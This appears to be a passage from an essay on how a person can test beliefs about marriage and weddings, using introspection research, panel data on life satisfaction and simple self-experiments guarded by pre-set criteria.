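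The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* advises caution about this result. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed them up. In an earlier version, people who gave their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed with the experts more, though only five people did this. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they gave. A student who disagrees with the experts isn't necessarily wrong about which jam he likes.

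Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this last problem by asking people later how satisfied they were. They let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first analysed their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice. The researchers accept that a change of attitude after reflection isn't bad in itself, since the new attitude might be better informed, though here it apparently wasn't.

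If Ana lists her reasons for wanting a large wedding, she may give too much weight to the cost and her mother's expectations, which are easy to describe, and too little to how it feels when everyone she knows is dancing. Rating every feature of every option may not help either. When Wilson and Schooler had students do this for college courses, the courses began to seem more alike. Ana could instead rate how much she wants each kind of wedding before and after she analyses them, and check later which rating was the better guide. Leaving the decision to her unconscious mind is unlikely to help. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people in which those who did puzzles instead of thinking about a decision chose no better than those who thought about it.

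### Looking it up and trying it out

Ana can learn a lot about her belief without examining herself. In 2003, Richard Lucas and colleagues reported on more than 24,000 Germans surveyed every year for up to fifteen years. People who married and stayed married had been happier than average well before the wedding. Their satisfaction rose around the time they married and then, on average, returned to about its earlier level. So if married people are happier, that may be partly because happier people are more likely to marry. The study doesn't show how people who never marry feel at eighty, and individuals varied widely. But it gives Ana a better reason to doubt her belief than a thought experiment could, whether or not her aunts conditioned her.

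She could test whether she wants two hundred guests by trying something close to each alternative. She couldn't learn this from a survey, because even if most couples with large weddings regretted them, she might not. She might go to a friend's small wedding, invite twenty people to her birthday one year and eighty the next, and write down each time how much she enjoyed it and whom she talked to. To remove the people she might want to impress, she could leave her family out of one of these parties and not post any photographs. If she enjoys the crowd just as much, she has some evidence that she likes crowds.

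These trials are imperfect, because a birthday differs from a wedding and one evening might be dull only because the band was bad. She may also have learned to enjoy crowds from her family. But unlike the imaginary tests, the trials show what she enjoys and not just what she expects to enjoy.

### Protecting the tests from their user

A person who chooses which belief to test can easily choose one she already wants to drop. Ana might test her aunts' opinion of bachelors but never her own opinion that her aunts are narrow-minded. To prevent this, she should choose the beliefs before she has any idea what the tests will show. She could write down twelve, including some she is proud of and some that embarrass her, and roll dice to decide which to test.

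She should also decide in advance what would count as passing. For her belief about people who never marry, she might write, "I'll give this up if a good study finds that they score within half a point out of ten of married people with similar health and income." If she waits until she sees the result, half a point can seem trivial or enormous. Brand and colleagues published their pass marks before collecting data for the same reason.

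Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each test wrongly flags a well-founded belief 20% of the time, and the tests err independently. If Ana runs six tests on such a belief, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. She could therefore condemn almost any belief she disliked by running tests until one flagged it, and excuse a belief she liked by stopping at the first test it passed. She should choose one or two tests for each belief beforehand and accept the results.

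Someone else should judge the result of a self-test where possible. If Ana wants to know whether she understands why a person might be happier unmarried, she can write a paragraph on it, mix it with two by colleagues who have never married, and ask another colleague to pick out hers. One paragraph won't prove much, since a guess would be right a third of the time, but it is better evidence than her own opinion of what she wrote.

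Finally, she can check the tests by applying them to a belief she has excellent reasons for, such as that wet stairs are slippery. If that belief fails a test, the test is too strict or she is using it badly.
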